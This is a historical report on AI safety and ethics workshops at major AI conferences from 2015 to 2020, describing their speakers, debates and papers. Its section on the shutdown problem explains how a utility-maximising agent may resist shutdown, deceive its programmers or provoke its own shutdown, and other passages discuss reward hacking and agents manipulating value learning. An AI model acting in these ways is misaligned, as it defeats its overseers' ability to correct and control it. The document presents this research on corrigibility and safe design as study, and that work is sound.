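# AI Safety Workshops and Symposia at Major AI Conferences, 2015–2020

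## What is a conference workshop, and which books and meetings are in question?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems go wrong, what harm they could do, and how their makers might prevent it. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers began to hold meetings on the safety, ethics and value alignment of AI at AAAI, IJCAI, ICML and NeurIPS, the conferences where much of the field publishes its work. Around the same time, a handful of popular books told general readers that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, about six months before the first of the meetings, so the books could have prompted the meetings. Judging whether they did depends partly on what these meetings were and how much it means when a conference hosts one.

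### The four conferences

AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and people also use the name for its annual conference. IJCAI is the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It began in 1969 and, according to IJCAI, met only in odd-numbered years until 2015 and every year from 2016. Both conferences cover the whole field. AAAI (2025) describes the scope of its conference as "the entirety of AI and its affiliated disciplines", which includes planning, logic, game playing, language and robotics.

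The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) cover machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by finding patterns in data instead of following rules that people wrote. NeurIPS began in 1987, and its acronym was NIPS until late 2018.

Workshops at AAAI and NeurIPS differed in range. *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016) describes 15 workshops, including one each on computer poker, smart electricity grids and ethics. *NIPS 2015 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (NeurIPS, 2015) suggests topics from neuroscience to statistical methods such as clustering, with speech and vision as applications.

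Interest in the machine learning conferences was also growing. Viktoriya Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, attended NIPS in 2015. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) reported that attendance had almost doubled in a year, to nearly 4,000 people, and that there were about 400 papers. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) reported almost 6,000 attendees the following year.

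### Why careers turn on conference papers

In most sciences, researchers build their reputations through journal articles and use conferences to discuss work in progress. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) advises universities that in computer science, rigorously reviewed conferences are the main place of publication, and that computer scientists rate them as highly as journals or higher. Some conferences accept fewer than one paper in five.

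The advice comes from the Computing Research Association, an American body that speaks for computing researchers. David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman made the case for it in the association's 1999 *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. They wrote that a conference paper reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal paper. Four or five people reviewed it, rather than the two or three a journal would use, and the author had to present it to other experts. They admitted that conference papers were short and that authors had little time to polish them. They also noted that theorists, unlike people who build and test systems, had a long tradition of expanding their conference papers for journals.

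In *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, Vrettas and Sanderson analysed citations to more than 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers and concluded that computer science values conferences more highly than any other discipline does.

A young researcher who wants a university post needs papers in the main programme of a conference like NeurIPS or AAAI, so a subject that never appears there is a risky choice for a doctorate. This gave people who wanted more work on AI safety a reason to bring the subject into these conferences, and a workshop was the easiest way to do it.

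### What goes on at a conference

The main programme consists of papers that reviewers have chosen from a large number of submissions. Authors present them as talks or posters, and the conference publishes them in its proceedings. A keynote, or invited talk, is a lecture to the whole conference by someone the organisers have chosen. A tutorial teaches an existing body of work to people who are new to it. The ICML 2019 tutorial *Safe Machine Learning*, for instance, was an overview of research on safety. In 2025, ICML had 3,260 main-track papers, 33 workshops, 12 tutorials and 5 invited talks (ICML, 2025).

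A workshop is a meeting attached to a conference, lasting half a day to two days, on one fairly narrow subject. It has its own organisers and speakers, and often its own small set of papers. The *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* gives attendance of between 25 and 65 people for each workshop that year.

A symposium, as NIPS used the word, was something bigger. The conference had dropped the format some years earlier and brought it back in 2015. In NeurIPS's *NIPS 2015 Call for Symposia* (2015), the general chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, offered room for up to three "as an experiment". Each was to run from three in the afternoon until nine at night, mostly with invited speakers, on an established theme of wider interest than a single workshop could claim. The symposium space held about 1,200 people. There were three symposia that December and, by the count in NeurIPS's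 *NIPS 2015* (2015), 38 workshops, so a symposium was the scarcer and more prominent slot. (AAAI also runs spring, summer and fall symposia, but those are separate small conferences and have nothing to do with this format.)

### How a workshop gets its place

Anyone in the field can propose a workshop. A few researchers write a proposal covering the subject, likely speakers and schedule, and submit it some months before the conference. For its 2015 meeting, IJCAI (2014) wanted two to four organisers who did not all work at the same institution, and preferred teams with differing perspectives. The organisers then do nearly everything else, including building the website, advertising, choosing the papers and running the day. NIPS did not pay workshop speakers' travel costs, though NeurIPS noted that some workshops had found outside money to bring speakers in.

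The conference's workshop chairs, who are researchers, decide which proposals to accept. In 2015, IJCAI judged proposals on their quality, the topic's interest to the likely audience, the balance of topics across all the workshops, past attendance if the workshop had run before, and the space available. IJCAI could also ask two teams with overlapping ideas to merge, and could cancel a workshop that attracted too few people to cover its costs. The process has since become more formal. Under *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026), appointed reviewers assess each proposal in writing before the chairs choose.

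Workshops review papers more lightly than the main programme does. A 2019 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference outside the four, is a fair example. In ICLR's *SafeML2019* (2019), the organisers asked for abstracts of up to four pages and told authors that reviewers need not read beyond that. Reviewers could see the authors' names. Authors could submit the same work to another conference at the same time, and there would be no formal proceedings.

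Authors often prefer that a workshop not publish their papers. As NeurIPS explains to organisers on its blog, formal publication at a workshop often prevents an author from submitting a longer version of the same work to a conference or journal. Careers depend on conference papers, so few people want to use up a good idea on a workshop. NeurIPS publishes no workshop proceedings, but some workshops elsewhere have published their papers. AAAI issued the papers from its 2016 ethics workshop as a technical report, and *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) collects that workshop's papers in a separate volume. If organisers only put papers on a website, the record lasts only as long as someone maintains the site.

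For these reasons, a workshop is limited evidence of the field's opinions. A conference workshop on the dangers of AI shows that a few researchers cared enough to organise it and that the chairs expected an audience, but not that the chairs or the thousands of other people at the conference agreed with them. Under ICML's *Call for Workshops* (2015), organisers controlled a workshop's content, which was "largely autonomous from the main conference". The NIPS chairs encouraged controversial subjects that year, so a place on the programme could even mean that a question was in dispute.

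The people who backed safety workshops seem to have seen them as a way to win over a field that was not yet convinced. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge co-sponsored one at NIPS in 2016, and said that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give authors somewhere to publish.

### Near-term safety, long-term safety and value alignment

Organisers of these meetings often divided AI safety into near-term and long-term problems. The clearest statement of this division is in the abstract for *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at ICLR 2019. Its organisers distinguished problems that already arise with today's systems from problems that more advanced systems may make worse, and said they wanted to bring together people working on each.

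Adversarial examples are a standard near-term safety problem. They are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. For example, changing a few pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, listed papers on adversarial examples under near-term safety, along with work on fairness, privacy and interpretability (making it possible to see why a model gives its answers).

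"Long-term" safety refers more to how capable an AI system is than to when it will be built. The off switch is an example. Many AI agents learn by trial and error to maximise a reward function, a numerical score that their designers specify. An agent that is switched off collects no more reward, so it may learn to avoid being switched off. In a present-day system, this is a nuisance that an engineer can fix, but it would be much more serious in a system that could anticipate what the engineer will do. Krakovna listed a poster on robots and off switches among the long-term work at NIPS in 2016.

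Value alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its users or society want, when those wants are hard to write down. *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues' description of their 2017 workshop, compares the problem to misaligned incentives among people. It also notes that learning agents often "hack" their reward function by finding a way to score well without doing what the designer intended.

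One answer is to have the machine infer the reward function from how a person behaves, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Krakovna gives the example of making coffee. In the classical version, a robot watches someone make coffee and infers what that person wants. In a newer version, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan presented at NIPS in 2016, the person shows the robot how to make coffee, and may do it differently from usual to teach it better.

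These labels overlap, so a paper's title or label is an unreliable guide to whether its authors had advanced AI in mind. Krakovna treated long-term safety and value alignment as a single category in 2019, while the ICML tutorial of the same year discussed the alignment of learning agents together with fairness, a problem in systems already in use. The ICLR panellists also linked adversarial examples to value alignment, because an agent that games its reward function has, in a sense, found an adversarial example for it. But one caution from the panels was that a fix for a near-term problem might not be general enough to help with the related long-term problem.

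### The books

Five popular books of these years, called the "risk books" here, argued in various ways that advanced AI could endanger humanity. The dates given are for the first edition in any country. For *Superintelligence*, that was the British edition; the American edition followed in September 2014.

| First published | Book | Author | Profession | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | A machine much cleverer than people could take control of the future, so the problem of controlling it has to be solved first. |
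| August 2017 | *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark | Physicist | AI may come to outdo people at everything, and society should decide now what future it wants and do the safety research to get there. |
| October 2019 | *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell | Computer scientist | Machines that pursue fixed objectives are dangerous; they should be unsure what people want and learn it from them. |
| March 2020 | *The Precipice* | Toby Ord | Philosopher | Humanity runs a serious risk of destroying its own future this century, and AI is the largest single source of that risk. |
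| October 2020 | *The Alignment Problem* | Brian Christian | Writer | Systems that learn from data and rewards already fail to do what people intend, and the stakes rise as they grow more capable. |

Only Russell had made a career in AI research before writing one of these books. Tegmark co-founded FLI. Christian's book fits the description least well, since much of it reports on machine learning researchers and the faults of systems already in use.

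### The meetings

The meetings began in January 2015 with a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI in Austin, Texas. Osborne, Weller and Shanahan's *Algorithms Among Us* followed at NIPS in Montreal on 10 December. In 2016, AAAI hosted a second ethics workshop in Phoenix on 13 February, which the Future of Life Institute (2016) advertised as *AI, Ethics and Society*. Steinhardt (2016) announced *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* for ICML in New York on 23 June, and *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* followed at IJCAI in July. Steinhardt and four colleagues organised a second *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December. In 2017, the *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017) met at AAAI in San Francisco on 4 February, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* at ICML in Sydney in August, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Aligned Artificial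 Intelligence* at NIPS on 9 December. In 2018, *Security in Machine Learning* met in December at NeurIPS, the new name for NIPS. In 2019, Espinoza and colleagues' SafeAI met at AAAI in Honolulu on 27 January, and the ICLR workshop took place in New Orleans on 6 May. AISafety met at IJCAI in Macao that year, which the computer science bibliography dblp dates to 11 and 12 August. *SafeAI 2020* met at AAAI in New York on 7 February 2020.

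## What was presented at the AAAI and IJCAI ethics workshops of 2015 to 2017?

The ethics workshops at AAAI and IJCAI brought together two groups of researchers. People in machine ethics wanted to build machines that make morally acceptable decisions, and they mostly had present-day robots and software in mind. The other group was concerned with machines far more intelligent than people and how anyone could keep control of them. The two groups met at four one-day workshops between January 2015 and February 2017, and a few attendees wrote accounts of them.

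### Austin, January 2015

The first workshop, on 25 January 2015, was one of 16 at that year's AAAI, according to *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* (2015). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher based in Australia, edited the papers, and dblp's *AAAI Workshop* lists 14 of them. Marco Guerini, Fabio Pianesi and Oliviero Stock asked whether a system may lie to persuade someone. Emanuelle Burton, Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei wrote about teaching AI ethics through science fiction, and Miles Brundage wrote about the future of work. Five papers dealt with advanced agents.

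In the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*, a speaker from the machine ethics side reported that nearly all the day's talks turned to the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five. Judging by the titles, this can only be true of the talks on moral dilemmas. Researchers wanted to know what changes when a computer makes the choice or advises a person who makes it. They asked whether the computer may claim that nobody is on the second track, or tell the person that pulling the lever would be heroic.

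Other talks were about how to build ethics into a machine. Michael and Susan Anderson considered a patient who skips medication, and asked how serious this has to be before a care robot should tell a doctor. Their system learned from the choices and explanations of a board of ethicists, and they proposed to test it by comparing its decisions with the board's. The Liverpool group used a filter instead. In earlier work by Alan Winfield, a robot discards any action that would let a person fall into a hole, even if the only action left is to collide with that person. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield added a simple way to state the robot's ethical priorities. They then used model checking, an automated method of proving things about a program, to show that the filter worked as its programmer intended.

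The audience doubted that a separate ethical layer could cope with more complicated situations. Many preferred a single utility function, which gives every option a score that already includes the ethics, so the machine just picks the highest. The Liverpool speaker warned that, with such a function, a machine that is still learning might avoid situations in which its human trainer would make it choose a lower-scoring option. The speaker cited a paper from the same workshop by Nate Soares and others on what they called corrigibility.

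This account is the best evidence of how the machine ethics group received the other group in Austin. The speaker treated corrigibility as a practical problem with training, and superintelligence does not come up in the account.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who later wrote *Life 3.0*, contributed *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: The Physics Challenge* to these workshops. "Friendly AI" was Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligent system designed to protect humanity and its values. Tegmark argued that such a system might be even harder to build than it seemed. To a physicist, everything is an arrangement of particles, so giving a superintelligent machine a goal means specifying which arrangements are better than others. Words like "life" and "meaning" have no agreed definition in terms of particles. Tegmark thought the future was unlikely to contain humans if nobody could define such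 words rigorously.

Three other papers were about how a machine gets its goals. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked at agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent already has some values while it is learning, so it may have a reason to manipulate the learning process. Bill Hibbard proposed a design for agents that would not tamper with the source of their rewards. Kaj Sotala suggested that a machine might learn fuzzy concepts such as well-being if it formed concepts the way human brains do.

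### The shutdown problem

The corrigibility paper came mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. MIRI released the paper in October 2014, three months after *Superintelligence* came out, and MIRI's *New paper* introduced corrigibility as a new problem area. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) takes two terms from Bostrom's book, but for its underlying argument it cites 2008 work by Stephen Omohundro and Yudkowsky and a 2012 article by Bostrom.

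The argument concerns agents that maximise expected utility, which means they score each possible outcome, weight the scores by probability and take the action with the highest total. Whatever its utility function, such an agent will usually score better if it keeps running and keeps that function. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it still judges the correction by its current goal, and by that standard the correction is a loss. So by default it has a reason to resist, or to deceive the programmers. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or helps with correction despite having this reason to resist.

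Soares and colleagues considered two obvious fixes and rejected both. The first was to penalise the agent for deception and for blocking the off switch. They objected that the agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so the penalties would only push it to look for methods that the definition of "deception" had missed. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second fix was to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it would learn from people. In their example, an agent whose task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

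They then reduced the problem to a toy model with a shutdown button. The agent acts once. The programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent sees which. Then it acts again. There are two utility functions: $U_N$ for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function $U$ with five properties:

- The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
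- It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
- Any other agents it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise it maximises $U_N$.

The simplest idea is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this can go wrong in either direction, depending on how many points the agent gets for shutting down. Some invented numbers show why. Say that normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can interfere, which costs it 1 point of normal work, and so lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are:

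| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Obstruct the programmers | Provoke the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | **15** | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down earns 0 points, the agent does best by obstructing the programmers. If it earns 20, the agent does best by provoking them, which Soares and colleagues called potentially very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to get people to shut it down. Leaving the button alone is best only in the middle row, where shutdown is worth exactly as much as normal work.

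A fixed number won't stay right for long, though, because the value of normal work changes. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery suddenly has a lot to lose from a shutdown. The indifference correction, which Soares and colleagues adapted from Armstrong, deals with this by recalculating the balance for every action. If the programmers press the button, the agent gets $U_S$ plus a correction $f$, which depends on its first action $a_1$:

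$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1]$$

The first term is the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. When $f$ is added to $U_S$, the $U_S$ terms cancel in expectation, so the agent expects $E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1]$ whether or not the programmers press the button. It therefore gains nothing by changing the chance that they press it. It still shuts down when they do, because by then $f$ is fixed and only $U_S$ depends on what the agent does next.

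Soares and colleagues showed that this fails in two ways. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, however little it is and however severely $U_S$ penalizes machinery that keeps running, because the correction cancels the penalty. The things the agent builds may therefore ignore the button even though the agent itself obeys it.

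The other failure is that the agent plans as if nobody will press the button, since its expected score depends only on the cases in which nobody does. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches has an expected score of 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the "not pressed" cases would be worth 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 in the other cases too. Its expected score would rise to 10, so it builds the arm. With higher stakes, it might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever they fail.

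Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about solving the machinery problem, because the method depends on the refund. They also acknowledged that they had assumed that shutting down was already defined, which is a hard part of the problem. For example, an agent that is halfway through constructing a building could stop at once or first make the site safe. They concluded that the problem was "wide-open" and said they had no plans to attach literal buttons to real agents. The paper is unusual for a conference paper because its main result is that the best available idea doesn't work.

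### Phoenix, February 2016

The second workshop opened with a morning of seven talks and six posters, again on a mixture of topics. Benjamin Kuipers spoke about human-like morality for robots, and Roman Yampolskiy presented a taxonomy of ways AI could become dangerous. Some work no longer belonged clearly to one side. David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman treated ethical decisions as a reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent learns from rewards. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison had a poster on using stories to teach human values to machines.

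Jessica Taylor of MIRI presented *Quantilizers*, which took another approach to the problem with maximisers. Utility functions leave things out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose only goal is to win money on the stock market, and which therefore has no reason to avoid causing a crash. The harder a system searches for the best-scoring action, the more likely it is to find one that scores well because of something the designers forgot. Taylor proposed a precise way to make the system search less hard.

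A quantilizer needs a utility function and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action. The base distribution might describe what a human would do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from what is left, in the original proportions. With $q = 1$ it imitates the human, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser.

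Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the most profitable one also crashes the market. The trader picks that plan one time in 1,000, while a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so it causes a crash one time in 100, ten times as often as the human.

Ten times is also the worst it can do. Dropping the bottom 90% of the distribution makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before, and in general at most $1/q$ times as likely. So for any hidden cost $c$ that is never negative,

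$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[c]$$

This holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is, as long as the base distribution is fairly safe. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on risk gets more expected utility.

Settling for a "good enough" result was an old idea with a well-known flaw, which is that an agent designed to do this might get its result by building a maximiser. A quantilizer is less likely to do this, because a human would rarely choose that action and the base distribution gives it a low probability.

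The guarantee depends on the base distribution, however. If people often do something disastrous, a quantilizer could do it up to ten times as often. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. One reason may be that a factor of ten on one choice can become a factor of 100 over two. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the choice to use a quantilizer should also depend on an action's hidden effects. A quantilizer gives the best guarantee available if those effects can only be harmful, but only plain imitation of the human is safe if they can be unlimited in both directions. The post described quantilization as one of the best ideas in AI safety so far, but noted that researchers had given it little attention and that it still needed to be tested in experiments.

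### The argument over the singularity

The most controversial talk in Phoenix was *Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen*, by the workshop's chair, Walsh. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines begin to improve themselves and quickly surpass humans. According to *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, Conn's (2016) report for FLI, Walsh argued that people know far more than they used to but learn no faster. A new language, for example, is as hard to learn as it ever was. He saw no reason to expect machines to teach themselves to learn faster when humans can't. Even if machines do improve themselves, he said, each generation might add only half as much as the one before, in which case intelligence would keep rising without ever passing a certain limit.

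Audience members objected during and after the talk. Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that Walsh was saying a singularity might not happen and the audience was saying it might, which are "two perfectly consistent viewpoints". Tegmark thought the uncertainty was itself a good reason to do research and plan ahead.

Tegmark had a point, because the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Walsh expected superintelligent machines but not an intelligence explosion, and ended the talk by warning about autonomous weapons and lost jobs. The first half of Walsh's argument seems weak. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years and nobody can rewrite one, but engineers can redesign a machine. The point about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss.

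In the afternoon, researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave short talks. FLI had scheduled Paul Christiano on human oversight, Stuart Russell on value alignment and Manuela Veloso on AI systems that explain themselves. Conn singled out two talks as immediately useful. Fuxin Li spoke about adversarial examples in image recognition, and Benjamin Rubinstein showed how small changes to a face can make a system mistake it for someone else's.

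Accounts of the closing panel conflict. Both include Vincent Conitzer, Stefano Ermon and Rubinstein. Albrecht and colleagues, in AAAI's magazine, add Russell, David Parkes and Percy Liang, while Conn adds Francesca Rossi, Soares, Yampolskiy and Tom Dietterich, who was president of AAAI. Conn is probably right, so Russell may well not have been on the panel. The magazine's list is identical to the one in the tentative schedule from January, whereas Conn's account appeared four days after the workshop, with a captioned photograph of the panel.

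The panel discussion lasted about an hour, and much of it was about people, including how anyone could be sure that designers would use AI ethically or that nobody would hack a well-behaved system. Someone suggested an AI that helps voters find the candidate who suits them, and others asked how voters would know that it wasn't secretly promoting a particular candidate. Goldsmith, who was in the audience, asked whether an AI should be able to feel pain, which led to another long discussion.

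A year later, several regulars from the machine ethics side, among them Walsh, Kuipers and Goldsmith, wrote about the singularity in a paper for teachers. They considered the subject worth teaching but ranked it below the problems they worked on themselves. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) says the singularity is probably "a low-probability problem" compared with the others it covers, but that the stakes are extremely high. It also calls *Superintelligence* "highly influential" and refers readers to MIRI for more.

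### New York, July 2016

The IJCAI workshop on 9 July had different organisers, three from Oxford and one from Leeds, and more philosophers and lawyers. Its aims, in University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), begin with dangers raised by "some researchers and pundits", from military drones to superintelligence. The organisers complained that much of this debate was taking place without the people who built AI, and they wanted to include them. This is some evidence that public alarm prompted the workshop, although the organisers didn't name a book.

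The morning was mostly about present-day problems. Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson presented early results suggesting that people understand a robot better if they can see how it selects its actions. Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan used automated trading as a test case for regulating autonomous agents. Rossi asked whether the mathematics AI researchers use to represent people's preferences could also represent moral principles, since both rank possible actions.

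In the afternoon the two groups argued more directly. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio blamed the fear of uncontrollable AI on misleading language, according to the University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York* (2016). They said the word "autonomy" leads people to imagine that machines have something like human free will, and that talk of what AI will do hides the humans who design and deploy it. They worried that the public's fear would impede research. Walsh followed with a version of the Phoenix talk, now called *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Soares then discussed how a machine might learn what to value from labelled examples, and warned that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

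The last speaker, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, accepted that superintelligence could be a problem but thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had misidentified the problem. They asked how to control what a superintelligent machine does, while Totschnig expected the real difficulty to be the political one of living in peace with other intelligent agents when each side can hurt the other. Trying to control such a machine, he thought, might even cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. His objection went deeper than Walsh's because it would still apply if superintelligence were certain to arrive.

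### San Francisco, February 2017

The topics listed for the AAAI workshops changed after 2016. That year's announcement included "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity". The list for the *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* omitted that topic and added value alignment. None of the MIRI researchers who had written for the earlier workshops was on the programme. The closing panel, *Value Alignment: what and how?*, included Russell, Conitzer and Walsh, along with Matthias Scheutz, who worked on robots that follow social norms.

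The off switch came up again in a talk by Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. Their approach relied on the robot being uncertain about what people want, which Soares and colleagues had thought insufficient two years earlier. If the robot is uncertain, a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something wrong. A robot that is trying to give the person what they want then has a reason to let them press it. Soares and colleagues had already pointed out a weakness in this approach. If the programmers made a mistake in the rules the robot uses to work out what people want, the robot can be confident, wrong and unwilling to stop.

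By this point, machine ethics and value alignment researchers were debating the same methods. Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz, who worked in machine ethics, criticised the proposal that machines should learn values from people's behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning. They argued that behaviour alone doesn't reveal the norms people hold each other to, such as what someone should have done but didn't. They favoured combining learning with explicit rules.

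Machine ethics and value alignment had not merged, though. *Control and Responsible Innovation*, a report from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, describes workshops that brought together leading people from both fields to look for ways to collaborate. These workshops would have been unnecessary if the AAAI meetings had already done this.

Less is known about the discussions in San Francisco than about those in Phoenix. *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Anderson, Barták and colleagues, 2017) has no report from the San Francisco workshop's organiser, only a summary reprinted from the workshop's papers. The summary mentions extra sessions on a White House AI initiative and on a New York University meeting about AI ethics.

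### From a workshop to a conference

The series ended after three workshops. In 2017 AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, announced a full conference on the same subject, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The ACM's special interest group on AI, SIGAI, helped to start it. According to ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017), the organizers started the conference because AI was increasingly affecting society and computer scientists could not deal with the results alone. They wanted philosophers, economists, lawyers and others to take part. The call for papers, AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), listed value alignment first among the concerns, followed by data and bias, regulation and the loss of jobs.

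A full conference probably also suited the authors' careers. Many of the same people took part. Rossi, who had spoken in Phoenix and New York, was one of four programme chairs. The others covered law, philosophy, and AI and jobs. Kuipers, who had helped to organise the 2017 workshop, and Mattei each presented a paper.

The first AIES met in New Orleans from 1 to 3 February 2018, just before AAAI. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists FLI among the sponsors. Kuipers and Mattei described the meeting in AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018), an issue of SIGAI's newsletter. Registration sold out at more than 300 people, whereas AAAI's workshops usually drew a few dozen. The opening panel, on the consequences of superhuman intelligence, filled an auditorium at Tulane University. The first session of papers the next morning covered social norms and value alignment, and the second covered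 bias and fairness. The meeting reminded Kuipers of IJCAI in 1973, where the papers had also been "all over the place" and often had little to do with each other.

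## What did Bostrom and leading machine learning researchers argue about at NIPS in 2015?

Nick Bostrom and some of the people building advanced AI argued mainly about whether it was too early to worry about its dangers, and whether machines would ever have motives that could make them dangerous. They debated at the NIPS symposium *Algorithms Among Us* in Montreal on 10 December 2015. Participants included Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook; Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014.

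### Why NIPS held the symposium

The symposium grew out of a conversation at the NIPS banquet in December 2014. Earlier that year Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and read *Superintelligence*, had said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Machine learning researchers found this ridiculous, because their systems were only beginning to recognise speech and objects. At the banquet, Neil Lawrence and a few others discussed how such talk might affect their research. They had different priorities, but all agreed that they should join the debate, or other people would speak for them.

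Lawrence, who became one of the general chairs for 2015, says the organisers brought symposia back for a separate reason, to give room to big topics such as deep learning that threatened to take over the conference. Michael Osborne, Adrian Weller and Murray Shanahan proposed a symposium on machine learning's effects on society, and it became one of the three. All three ran at the same time, so it had to compete for its audience. Kreiman (2016), in *Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) 2015 Review*, counted about 600 people at the symposium on brains and machines.

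Conn (2015) introduced the organisers in *NIPS Symposium 2015*. Osborne, at Oxford, studied how computers affect the job market, and Weller, at Cambridge, worked on machine learning. Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, had advised the makers of the film *Ex Machina* and written the book *The Technological Singularity*.

Osborne and colleagues told machine learning researchers that they had to engage with public debate "so as not to become the victim of it", as they thought had happened to researchers in genetic engineering. They named privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as the main subjects. They did not list superintelligence, although two of the three panels were about human-level AI and what might follow it.

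The fullest written accounts are by Ariel Conn and Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI, which co-sponsored the symposium. Both had helped to organise it, and FLI wanted more safety research, so a third account from someone in the audience is useful. Stephanie Hyland, who was at NIPS to present a poster on healthcare, published notes on the afternoon sessions in *NIPS 2015 by the day* (2015).

### Jobs, blame and objective functions

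The afternoon began with near-term issues. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, said that machines had replaced muscle power and that computers were now starting to replace mental work. Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, asked who is to blame when a self-driving car does what its makers programmed it to do and hits a wall to save a child. He also asked whom to trust when a doctor and a diagnostic program disagree. Hyland noted that the instinct to trust the doctor is harder to defend if the program has the better record.

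Jobs came up throughout the day. According to Conn's *The AI Wars* (2015), LeCun argued that the world had recovered from the loss of jobs to the steam engine. Brynjolfsson and Ng replied that technology was now changing much faster. Ng, who was the least worried about general AI, called unemployment "the biggest challenge".

One exchange on the first panel came close to discussing value alignment. A panellist (Hyland was fairly sure it was Lawrence) said that some ethical questions have no right answer because nobody knows the objective function, the score a system is supposed to maximise, so trying to encode a single system of values might be futile. Another panellist answered that robust loss functions let engineers work with an objective that may be wrong.

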